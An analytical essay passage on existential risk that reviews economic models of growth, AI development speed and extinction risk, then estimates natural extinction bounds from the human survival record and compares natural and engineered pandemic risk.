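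In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth would bring both more consumption and less risk.

### Where the result fails

One requirement is that β exceed α, or people cannot reduce the hazard without letting their consumption shrink towards nothing. The model also assumes that everything affecting risk speeds up together, or that good policy makes up the difference. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protection improves with the calendar rather than with technology:

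h_t = A_t / (1 + t)²

If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the hazard adds up to 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard adds up to infinity and the chance is zero. People who worry about the pacing problem have something close to this second case in mind. Faster laboratory work doesn't make legislatures act faster, and treaties and habits of caution may also mature at their own speed.

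The planner is the weakest part of the argument, because no single planner weighs consumption against safety for the whole world. In a forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that governments may pursue dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Actual spending also looks far from optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, although they think this leaves out a great deal, including the cost of regulation. In a 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction*, the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh reports a calculation by the economist Charles Jones that spending 1% of output every year against AI risk alone could be justified even with no weight on future generations. One per cent of world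 output is around a trillion dollars.

Transition risk makes the result even less certain. To include it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If policy doesn't respond, doubling the speed multiplies the combined hazard from a given set of inventions by 2^(ζ−1). Faster progress therefore lowers the combined hazard when ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged when ζ is 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1. In the example of the three inventions, ζ is about 2 if haste doubles each one's risk.

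In the model, a good policy response can make faster development safer, partly because one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, which works equally well however many laboratories are active, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

In the revised version, haste can be harmful. 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage stating that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate is then finite, but still above zero as long as there is any state risk. In the example of the three inventions, if the risk of each rises in proportion to speed, the safest path takes about 78 years and carries a total risk of 14.4%, slightly less than the 14.8% of the century-long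 path.

Another objection, from a commenter in the discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, is that if risk is low now and very high later, stopping might be better than passing through the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can reply that permanent stagnation leaves some risk in place forever. That reply applies to stopping permanently, but most proposed pauses are temporary, and people could use the time to make the next step safer.

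*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post about when to deploy a superintelligent AI system, treats that case. It combines a constant background hazard h with a deployment risk p that falls exponentially while people wait. Waiting helps until

p / (1 − p) = h / r

where r is the yearly rate at which p falls. Suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the risk of deploying today is 20%, and safety work reduces that risk by about 5% a year. The best choice is to wait about 46 years, until the deployment risk has fallen to 2%. The total risk is then 6.4%, counting the years of waiting, instead of 20%. If nobody did any safety work in the meantime, the same wait would only add background risk.

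### Jones's dilemma

Jones asks a different question: how much risk would be worth taking for a richer world? In Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, AI may greatly accelerate growth but may also cause human extinction. A summary of a talk he gave, from the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023), describes a planner who chooses how many years to use AI. More years mean higher consumption and a higher chance of extinction. The planner maximises

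(probability of survival) × (utility from consumption)

The Digital Speaker's *AI*, a brief popular account, gives one of Jones's examples, in which AI raises growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. After 40 years, people are about 50 times richer, and the accumulated risk is about one in three. Jones's model implies that people might accept this trade-off.

Another year of AI is worth its risk until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which here is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. Suppose a year of life is initially worth 6. How long the planner continues then depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If γ is 1, the value of a year of life rises slowly, as 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when people are about 55 times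 richer, which takes 40 years of continuous growth at 10% and carries a total risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, the value rises as 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. The planner then stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, the planner would not start with either value of γ.

The answer changes if AI also helps people live longer. Extra years of life don't lose value as extra income does, and they offset the years of life that the planner is risking. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. But he counts only people alive today and leaves future generations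 to later work. His figure therefore concerns what might be good for the present population and doesn't show that speed makes human extinction less likely.

Jones agrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner more than their conclusions suggest. In both models, a high γ makes rich people less willing to risk their lives for more wealth. But Jones's planner can stop using AI and be safe, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the world is already dangerous. Bostrom makes a similar assumption when he compares superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The case for stopping therefore depends on how dangerous the world would be afterwards, and anyone who wants to hurry has to show that AI would remove the existing danger.

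### Speeding up protection first

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord considers what would happen if every kind of progress moved forward by a year. People would gain from reaching each improvement sooner if humanity's end stayed on the same date, but not if the end also came a year earlier. Ord thinks we know too little about which would happen to make a good case for general acceleration, and suggests advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

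Bostrom's principle of differential technological development applies this idea to protective and dangerous technologies, and it can work even if the overall pace stays the same. In Leigh's model, the probability of extinction rises with dangerous capability, A (here only the dangerous part of technology), and falls with defensive capacity, D. Screening orders for synthetic DNA slows the growth of A, while rapid diagnostic tests and adaptable vaccines add to D. Leigh expects markets to favour A, because a company can sell a more capable product, while much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to rivals and people not yet born.

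Competition can make it harder to predict whether faster development raises total risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms racing to build advanced AI. In the model, giving every firm more resources always makes the expected arrival of advanced AI earlier. Because firms divide the extra resources between speed and safety, the risk of doom can rise or fall, depending on which side of a cutoff the firms are on.

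It is unclear whether anyone can tell the two kinds of technology apart. As Leigh acknowledges, better biological models can help people design both vaccines and pathogens, and faster DNA synthesis helps both medicine and malicious experiments. Von Neumann made much the same objection to banning dangerous technologies.

The objection is strongest against attempts to sort whole fields of science into good and bad, but differential development doesn't need a clean division. A technology that adds to both A and D still reduces risk if its defensive effect is larger. Wastewater monitoring is easy to judge because it warns defenders earlier and helps attackers very little. Faster DNA synthesis is harder to judge, and its net effect may depend on whether suppliers screen their customers. The policy is therefore most useful for safeguards with few offensive uses, and much less useful for general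 tools whose users nobody can foresee.

### What unmeasured numbers allow

Nobody has measured α, β or ζ for existential catastrophes. Economists have estimated γ from ordinary behaviour, but no population has ever become 50 times richer in 40 years, so nobody knows whether the same value would hold. Leigh contrasts existential catastrophes with house fires, which strike about one home in 300 each year. Insurers can use that record to price the risk, but there is no comparable record of human extinctions.

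Even the calculations are easy to get wrong. A forum post extending Jones's model, "The AI Dilemma", originally included a table of the best lengths for a pause in AI development. According to an August 2025 correction, the code had found local optima rather than global ones, and a pause was best in some cases after all.

These models can still rule out bad arguments. If there is any constant background hazard, stopping for ever cannot be perfectly safe. If safety measures don't speed up with technology, a faster path is not necessarily safer. The models can also be used to find which unknown number matters most in a particular dispute, and how large it would have to be to change the answer. They do not provide the number itself, so they cannot establish that AI is more dangerous than nuclear war.

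The case for faster development depends partly on the background risk. If that risk is 0.1% a year, much of which might come from nuclear weapons, halving the length of the three-invention path lowers total risk unless haste raises each invention's risk from 2% to more than about 3.6%. If the background risk is only 0.01% a year, the limit falls to about 2.2%. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI could therefore disagree about how fast to develop it because one thinks nuclear war is more likely.

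## Natural disasters and the record of human survival

Natural hazards account for part of the background risk that makes delay dangerous, and researchers have better data on them than on any other part. *Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years of eruptions, asteroid impacts, ice ages and disease. If natural hazards had carried a high yearly risk of extinction, the species would almost certainly have died out by now. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated how high that risk could have been in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*.

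Researchers cannot directly measure the risk of human extinction from natural hazards, because our species has never gone extinct. Adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards would leave out any that nobody has discovered. The length of human survival reflects all natural hazards, including undiscovered ones.

### Deriving the bound

Let μ be the chance that natural causes wipe out humanity in a given year, and suppose that it stays constant. The chance of surviving 200,000 years is then

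(1 − μ)^200,000 ≈ e^(−200,000μ)

This chance would be about 1 in 490 million if μ were 1 in 10,000, and about 82% if μ were 1 in a million. Our survival is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate but is consistent with the lower one.

To get a bound, one has to decide how small the chance of survival must be before rejecting a value of μ. With a cut-off of 10%,

e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1

μ = ln(10) / 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115

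which is about 1 in 87,000 a year. A much stricter cut-off of one in a million replaces ln(10), about 2.3, with ln(1,000,000), about 13.8. The bound rises to roughly 1 in 14,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues have modest confidence that the true risk is below the 1 in 87,000 figure and are nearly certain that it is below 1 in 14,000.

A longer record gives a tighter bound, so the researchers repeated the calculation using the ages of a modern-looking human fossil from Morocco, the split between our ancestors and the Neanderthals, and the whole genus *Homo*.

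| Starting point | Years survived | Bound with a 10% cut-off | Bound with a one-in-a-million cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year (0.1% a century) | 1 in 14,000 a year (0.7% a century) |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 (0.07%) | 1 in 23,000 (0.4%) |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 (0.04%) | 1 in 43,000 (0.2%) |
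| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 (0.01%) | 1 in 140,000 (0.07%) |

These figures are upper limits rather than estimates, and a true risk of one in a billion a year would fit the same history. The 10% cut-off means that a species facing a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year would have had a 10% chance of lasting as long as ours has. It doesn't mean that the true risk has a 10% chance of being higher. If the risk varied over time, the same calculation limits its average.

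The figure for the genus needs the most care because it counts the whole two million years as survival, even though several human species, including *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, died out in that time while some relative survived. But the fossils of the lost species suggest a similar figure. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the yearly risk of extinction was constant, those lifespans correspond to a risk of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million per year. Our own ancestors probably helped drive some of these species extinct, so even these estimates may include more than natural risks.

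Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared the bound with extinction rates for other mammals. Published estimates range from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. The highest is equivalent to a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year, which is well below 1 in 87,000 but above the tightest figure of 1 in 870,000. Humans should be harder to wipe out than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and can eat many kinds of food.

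### Are survivors a biased sample?

Only survivors can examine the record. Suppose humans lived on a thousand planets and nearly all of these populations soon died out. The few that lasted long enough to study fossils would all find an unbroken record of human survival, and their scientists might wrongly conclude that their planets had always been safe. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect.

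Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much observer selection bias could distort their result. They assumed that a new human species has to reach some further stage, such as writing or science, before anybody can study its past. They then asked how likely a 200,000-year survival record would be among only the species that reach that stage.

In the simplest model, a species develops science by chance, at a constant rate. Suppose this takes a million years on average, while extinction typically comes after a thousand years. Almost every species would then die out before developing science. The exceptions would be those that developed it unusually fast, after about a thousand years, because hardly any of the slower ones would survive long enough. Their scientists would find that their species had existed for about a thousand years. A history as long as ours would be very surprising even among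 these species, so it remains good evidence against a high extinction rate.

In this model, the distortion loosens the bound of 1 in 14,000 to at most about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000, however slowly science tends to arrive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues got similar results when they let the arrival of science become more likely over time or required several steps in sequence before it, unless they chose values that made early science almost impossible.

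The last model assumes that science always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop. Every species that develops it will then have survived at least that long, however great the danger was, so the length of its survival can't be used to estimate the risk.

They think this model is implausible. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have about a 1 in 490 million chance of reaching its 200,000th year. (They give 1 in 200 million, but the formula gives 1 in 490 million.) Anyone who accepts that humans were that lucky has little reason to rule out an early start to science. Archaeological evidence also counts against a fixed timetable. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. However, this evidence concerns art and tools rather than science, which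 humanity has developed only once, so nobody can check how much its timing might have varied.

The best answer to the worry about survivorship bias is evidence that depends less on human survival. The extinction of another mammal species ten million years ago had little effect on whether people exist today to find its bones. The same is true of ancient mass extinctions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count 18 in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

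### Asteroids, eruptions and exploding stars

The table below compares the usual interval between natural disasters with the 200,000 years our species has existed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compiled many of the intervals.

| Event | Average interval | Expected number in 200,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 140 m | 11,000 to 25,000 years | 8 to 18 |
| Super-eruption | 17,000 years | 12 |
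| Eruption the size of Toba | 60,000 to 6 million years | 0.03 to 3 |
| Asteroid over 1 km | 500,000 years | 0.4 |
| Asteroid over 5 km | 6 million years | 0.03 |
| Flood basalt | 20 to 30 million years | 0.01 or less |
| Nearby stellar explosion | 100 to 500 million years | 0.002 or less |

Our ancestors must have lived through the events at the top many times. They probably never faced those at the bottom, so their survival is evidence that such events are rare, but not that people could survive one.

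The estimate of 11,000 years between impacts by asteroids over 140 metres comes from Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*. They simulated the paths of five million asteroids over 150 years, and three hit the Earth. One more hit would have shortened the interval to about 8,000 years, and one fewer would have lengthened it to about 17,000. Two other recent studies they list put it at about 25,000. An asteroid of this size could devastate a region. A much larger one, like the 10-kilometre asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs, could also throw up enough dust to stop photosynthesis and cause a mass extinction. Nugent and colleagues stress that models of these global effects are uncertain because researchers have so little data to check them against.

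Asteroids are unusual among natural hazards because people can find them in advance. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, estimate that 830 ± 60 near-Earth objects are wider than 1 kilometre and about 20,000 are wider than 140 metres. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 discoveries wider than 1 kilometre, with about 50 still to find. It lists 11,373 wider than 140 metres, with about 14,000 still to find. The two sources' totals differ partly because astronomers usually infer size from brightness, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one.

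The European Space Agency counted 43,112 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes in November 2026. Its risk list contained the 2,215 whose impact it could not yet rule out, but Nugent and colleagues say no known asteroid has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth.

If an asteroid over 1 kilometre wide hits Earth every 500,000 years on average, and astronomers have ruled out about 95% of them as threats, the chance of an impact in the coming century falls from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 100,000. This is close to Ord's figure of 1 in 120,000. Astronomers have found only about 40% of asteroids over 140 metres. A ten-year survey that began in Chile on 29 June 2026 should raise that share to about 70%, according to the Planetary Society's *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory*.

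Surveys can also produce temporary alarms. Kofler, in *Near Earth Asteroids*, recounts how astronomers found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that seemed to have a chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. It was about 60 metres wide and could have caused severe blast damage up to 80 kilometres away. The estimated chance of impact rose to 3.1% in early 2025, then fell to 0.004% by 24 February as astronomers made more observations. If the estimate had stayed high, governments might have tried to deflect the asteroid. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid's moon about 150 metres across and shortened the moon's orbit by 33 minutes. A similar mission might work on an asteroid of about that size, given years or decades of warning, but nobody has tried it on one large enough to threaten humanity.

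Volcanoes give no such long warning, and super-eruptions, which eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, may be much more common than researchers used to think. An older estimate put them about 1.1 million years apart, but Rougier and colleagues reduced this to 17,000 years in 2018. If every super-eruption killed everybody, that rate would be about as high as the bound of 1 in 14,000 allows, and our species would have had only about a 1 in 130,000 chance of lasting 200,000 years. But Baum lists four eruptions at or above the threshold in the past 100,000 years, so most of them are plainly survivable.

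The largest of the four was Toba, in present-day Indonesia, which ejected roughly ten times the threshold amount about 74,000 years ago. Newer evidence suggests its effects were milder than researchers once thought. They had believed it nearly wiped out humanity, because some climate models showed the world cooling by 8 to 17°C and human genes seemed to show a sharp fall in population at around the same time. More recent modelling finds less than 4°C of cooling in the parts of Africa where people lived. Sediments from Lake Malawi show no sign of a severe volcanic winter, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most great apes show no population crash either, although eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may be exceptions.

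These records could still miss a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery, because some of the climate data average over decades. But they make it unlikely that humans nearly went extinct, and according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could wipe out our species.

Flood basalts are enormous outpourings of lava that last for hundreds of thousands of years. Researchers have linked them to three of the five largest mass extinctions, but they are extremely rare. Stellar explosions close enough to strip away much of the ozone layer are even rarer. Baum considers them the only known natural hazard that present-day civilization would have no hope of surviving, and reports an estimated probability of about 1 in 330 million a year.

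On the pessimistic assumption that every asteroid over 5 kilometres, every flood basalt and every nearby stellar explosion would kill everyone, these hazards would together cause an extinction about once in 4 million years. Excluding the asteroids that astronomers have ruled out would lower the rate further. Even the pessimistic rate is several times lower than the upper bound of 1 in 870,000 per year. The bound therefore allows for further risk from pandemics and undiscovered hazards, but the difference is not evidence that they pose that much risk.

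### Would the record protect a modern city?

Baum thinks other researchers have drawn too much comfort from this record. The bound assumes that the risk has stayed roughly constant. The hazards themselves probably have, since it would be a strange coincidence if asteroids or volcanoes had become more dangerous just as civilization appeared. But the way people live has changed enormously. For nearly all of those 200,000 years they were scattered foragers, with no power grids, container ports or nuclear weapons that a natural disaster could disrupt.

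Solar storms are his clearest example. In 1859, a storm known as the Carrington event disrupted telegraph systems. Estimates of how often storms that large occur range from once in 100 years to once in 500. Such a storm would not have harmed foragers, but today it could damage electricity networks, satellites and pipelines. Some studies put the losses in the trillions of dollars, and recovery might take several years. Even stronger storms struck in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE, and researchers have hardly studied what one would do now.

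A natural event could also start a human-made disaster. Baum counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space exploded in the atmosphere or hit the ground and prompted some military reaction. Small asteroids can release as much energy as a nuclear weapon, and he worries that a government might mistake one for an attack. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with an early-warning radar in Alaska, and American forces suspected the Soviet Union was jamming it before a strike.

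Even a modest eruption could do unusual damage, depending on its location. In 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed airports across northern Europe, although it ejected less than a thousandth as much material as a super-eruption. Baum points to research on worse locations, including the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping route, and Taiwan, which makes many of the world's semiconductors.

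He concludes that natural risks may be substantially larger than earlier studies suggest. He calls this conclusion tentative and doesn't quantify the total risk.

The objection is fairly weak if the question is extinction. Modern people depend on fragile systems, but there are eight billion of them, living in almost every environment on Earth, with stored food and far more knowledge than their ancestors had. If the power failed for years, a great many city dwellers might starve, but communities that grow their own food would be much more likely to survive. Under the forecasting tournament's definition, a few thousand survivors would be enough to avoid extinction. Baum imagines a future in which nobody practises subsistence farming, so a collapse of civilization kills everyone. That would change the answer, but it doesn't describe the present world. Even in his worst cases, he considers collapse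 more likely than extinction. Disease is the most important exception, because modern travel could carry an infection to isolated groups that it would never have reached in the past.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also reply that if modern conditions pushed a natural risk to more than twice their bound, most of that risk would come from the modern conditions. This is correct, and it matters when ranking natural hazards against human-made ones. A war that began with a misidentified asteroid would belong mainly under nuclear weapons, though classifying it that way would not reduce the danger.

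Baum is right that the long record of human survival is almost useless for estimating the risk that civilization will collapse. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old, and applying the 10% cut-off to that period allows a risk as high as about 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2% a century. Modern global civilization is much younger. If it is 200 years old, the same method allows a 68% chance of collapse in the next century. That figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and it is so high because 200 years of survival can rule out very little.

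A better way to estimate the risk of collapse is to start with how often each hazard occurs. Super-eruptions that occur once every 17,000 years have about a 0.6% chance of happening in a given century, so the chance that one causes a collapse can be no higher than that. Solar storms the size of the 1859 Carrington event have an 18% to 63% chance per century, but neither that storm nor the one in 1921 brought down civilization, and existing studies don't suggest that a repeat would. How much of either figure to count as collapse risk depends on how well food and power systems would cope, which nobody has measured. The natural risk of collapse might therefore be many times higher than the natural risk of extinction, and much less certain.

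### What 80 quiet years can show

Baum also uses a simpler formula for the probability of something that has never happened:

P = 1 / (3n)

Here n is the number of years without the event. For natural extinction, n is 200,000 and P is about 1 in 600,000 a year. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so n is about 80 and P is about 0.4% a year, or roughly one chance in three over a century. The annual nuclear figure is about 2,500 times the natural one, and Baum notes that this kind of reasoning helped persuade several researchers that human-made dangers are much greater.

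The difference in this comparison comes entirely from n, so it is not evidence that nuclear weapons have a 0.4% chance of wiping out humanity each year. The formula assigns the same 0.4% to the United Nations, which also dates from 1945 and has not caused human extinction either. It would assign 33% to a technology that arrived last year, even a harmless one.

If nuclear weapons carried a 0.4% yearly risk of extinction, humanity would have had about a 73% chance of surviving the past 80 years. If the risk were one in a billion, the chance would have been almost 100%. Both fit what happened, and the lower risk fits slightly better. With the same 10% cut-off as before, 80 years of survival rules out only risks above about 2.8% a year. The short record therefore sets a very weak upper limit on the risk and gives no reason to think the risk is near that limit.

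Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they base this on other evidence, which they admit is far more speculative. They take President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of leading to nuclear war, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction. The extinction risk that year would then have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk.

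The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption, and the comparison with the natural bound depends on it. With a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, the extinction risk from nuclear war would exceed the bound of 1 in 870,000 if more than about one such war in 8,700 killed everyone. To judge whether that is plausible, researchers have to study how wars start and how smoke affects harvests, because they cannot work it out by counting the years since 1945.

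## Pandemics, natural and engineered

Humanity's record of survival puts an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes, including disease, but not on the risk from diseases that people create. Natural pandemics therefore belong with asteroids and volcanoes, and engineered ones with new technologies such as AI. A ranking of AI against "pandemics" needs to specify which kind is meant.

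People often don't distinguish natural pandemics from engineered ones. *AI could possibly end humanity*, a September 2026 New York Times article by Broad and Metz, cites Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that a pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within a century, but leaves out that he gave this figure for engineered pandemics. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports that his figure for natural pandemics is 1 in 10,000, which is about 300 times lower.

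### How large epidemics get

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists death tolls for some of the worst epidemics in history. The table below adds two estimates from ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, for the Americas and for the 1918 influenza pandemic.

| Epidemic | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian, 6th century | 25 million, over 10% of the world's population |
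| Black Death, 14th century | Over 25% of Europe's population |
| Diseases that colonists brought to the Americas, 15th and 16th centuries | 90% of the indigenous population |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 1% to 5% of the world's population |
| Smallpox, 20th century | Perhaps 500 million over several decades |

If the estimated death toll of the plague of Justinian is right, a natural disease has already killed a tenth of humanity. The deaths may have taken longer than five years, however, which is the limit in the forecasting tournament's definition of a global catastrophe.

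A list of famous epidemics doesn't show how often to expect another. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, tried to find out from records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with death tolls for 182 of them. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and effective treatments had changed how outbreaks ended. They measured each epidemic by its intensity:

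intensity = deaths ÷ (world population × duration in years)

Among the larger epidemics, the chance of exceeding a given intensity i was roughly proportional to i^(−0.71), a relationship known as a power law. Very large epidemics are therefore less rare than one might expect, since an epidemic ten times as intense as another is only about five times as rare.

The 1918 influenza killed about 5.7 people per thousand per year. If epidemics keep starting as often as they did between 2000 and 2019, Marani and colleagues expect one at least that intense about every 400 years, with a range of 332 to 489. They expect one at least as intense as COVID-19, which killed 0.33 people per thousand per year, every 59 years. But lockdowns and other measures reduced COVID-19's death rate. If it would have killed eight times as many people without them, an epidemic at least that deadly should occur about every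 209 years, and a person who lives to 100 has a 38% chance of seeing one.

These intervals could shorten. People are changing the environment in ways that expose them to new animal diseases, so even "natural" pandemics depend partly on human activity. Marani and colleagues calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, an epidemic like that of 1918 would occur about every 127 years.

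Their curve also allows a rough estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe. To kill 10% of humanity within five years, an epidemic would have to kill at least 20 people per thousand per year. If the power law holds at that intensity, such epidemics occur about once every 1,000 years, a chance of about 10% per century. The chance of a global catastrophe would be lower, because an epidemic could reach that intensity but end after a year, having killed only 2% of humanity.

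Modern medicine might lower that estimate again. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises a different estimate, an average of 3.3 million outbreak deaths a year, because the 1918 influenza raises that average almost tenfold and struck before doctors had antibiotics. Most of the epidemics that Marani and colleagues used also struck before then. But antibiotics do not kill viruses, and COVID-19 killed about 2.5 million people a year in a world with intensive care and, before long, vaccines.

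In *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, Manheim (2018) argues that the historical record supports much weaker conclusions than either side wants. Earlier analysts had noted that history contains almost none of the most extreme natural pandemics, concluded they must be rare, and recommended giving them less attention than artificial threats. Manheim objects that historical data are a biased sample and that the underlying risk changes over time. For example, an epidemic that destroyed a society may have left nobody to write about it, and medieval records cannot show what a disease would do in a world with air travel.

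Manheim claims that the risk from natural pandemics is more uncertain than people think, so it could be lower or higher, though this is sometimes taken as an argument that it is higher. The uncertainty weakens the case for ignoring natural pandemics, because that case relied on confidence that the risk was low.

### Why natural disease would probably leave survivors

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, although they think disease could contribute in combination with other disasters. They cite a study that found disease played some part in 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Most recorded cases involve amphibians. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention one mammal, a rat that lived only on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, but its extinction is weak evidence about the risk to humans,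 who live almost everywhere.

To kill everyone, a disease would have to reach remote communities, overcome rare genetic resistance and escape every attempt to detect and treat it. Evolution also tends to select against such a disease, because a pathogen that kills its hosts quickly gives them less time to infect others. Some infections kill nearly everyone who goes untreated, and others have reached almost every community on Earth, but no known disease is that deadly, has spread that widely and resists treatment.

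The worst recorded losses were among peoples exposed to several new diseases at once, with no immunity to any of them. In north-eastern America, the Massachusett lost 86% of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95% and the Western Abenaki 98%. If a pandemic killed 98% of people today, about 160 million would survive. Recovery from such a catastrophe might take centuries or fail, but the number of survivors would be 32,000 times the tournament's extinction threshold.

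Marani and colleagues make no claim about extinction, and the power law very likely breaks down somewhere between the worst recorded epidemics and the death of everybody. If it held that far, an epidemic that killed everyone within a year, an intensity of 1,000 per thousand, would occur about once every 16,000 years. At that rate, our species would have had only about a 1 in 260,000 chance of lasting 200,000 years. Epidemics were probably rarer among scattered foragers, which may explain some of the discrepancy between this estimate and our survival.

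### Three ways to estimate the engineered risk

People have used disease as a weapon many times, with limited results so far. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found that at least one state had an offensive biological weapons programme in most years of the twentieth century. They counted 18 cases of use or possible use by states between 1915 and 2000. The deadliest, an outbreak that followed a Japanese attack in China, killed an estimated 30,000 people. One survey of bioterrorism lists 42 incidents from 1972 to 2014, in which the only deaths were the five from the anthrax letters of 2001.

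No engineered pandemic is known to have happened, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction indirectly, using three methods.

In an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, the median estimate of the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, compared with 0.05% for a natural one. The question was the right one, but nobody had tested whether the participants were good at estimating such risks, and people who attend a conference on catastrophe may be unusually worried about it.

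Millett and Snyder-Beattie's next method starts from an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that accidents in American research on dangerous pathogens have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year of starting a global pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and quadrupled the result to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would end in an existential catastrophe.

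The last method extends a power law for the death tolls of past attacks. Among terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons, the share that kill more than N people falls roughly as N^(−0.5), so

5,000,000,000^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

or about 1 attack in 71,000 would kill more than five billion. With one attack a year, and a 10% chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction, the risk is about 1 in 700,000 a year. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 1 in 2 million.

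| Method | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|
| Conference survey (to 2100) | 2% |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power law for terrorism and war | 0.005% to 0.014% |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie present all of them as rough guesses, and the estimates depend heavily on uncertain assumptions. They call the 1 in 10,000 in the laboratory method "somewhat arbitrary". If it were 1 in 100, the top of that range would be 0.8% instead of 0.008%. The terrorism estimate extrapolates a power law from attacks that killed a handful of people to one that kills billions. If the exponent were 0.41, as it is for war, the estimate would be more than seven times higher. If the power law for natural epidemics fails before it reaches extinction, this one may fail too.

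The low estimates, which come from the two methods that use historical data, also leave out what Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the main source of future danger, which is that biotechnology may put advanced weapons within reach of many more people. The survey participants could take this into account, but they had no data to constrain their high estimate, so it rests on little besides this concern.

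The tightest bound on all natural extinction risk is 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. The two historical methods produce figures around or below that. The true natural risk may be far lower than its bound, so engineered pathogens could still be the greater danger, but past data don't establish that they are. The belief that engineered pandemics are much more likely to cause extinction than natural hazards rests mostly on a judgement about how biotechnology will develop.

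The case that pandemics could cause a global catastrophe is much stronger than the case that they could cause human extinction. If the yearly chance of a pandemic from laboratory research is between 0.016% and 0.8%, the chance over a century is between about 1.6% and 55%. Gryphon Scientific estimated that an escaped natural strain of influenza might kill 4 million to 80 million people, which is below the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, but other researchers have suggested up to a billion deaths for a modified strain. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, told Broad and Metz that if he had to worry about either an AI or a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions, he would worry about the virus, though he was not comparing the risks of extinction.

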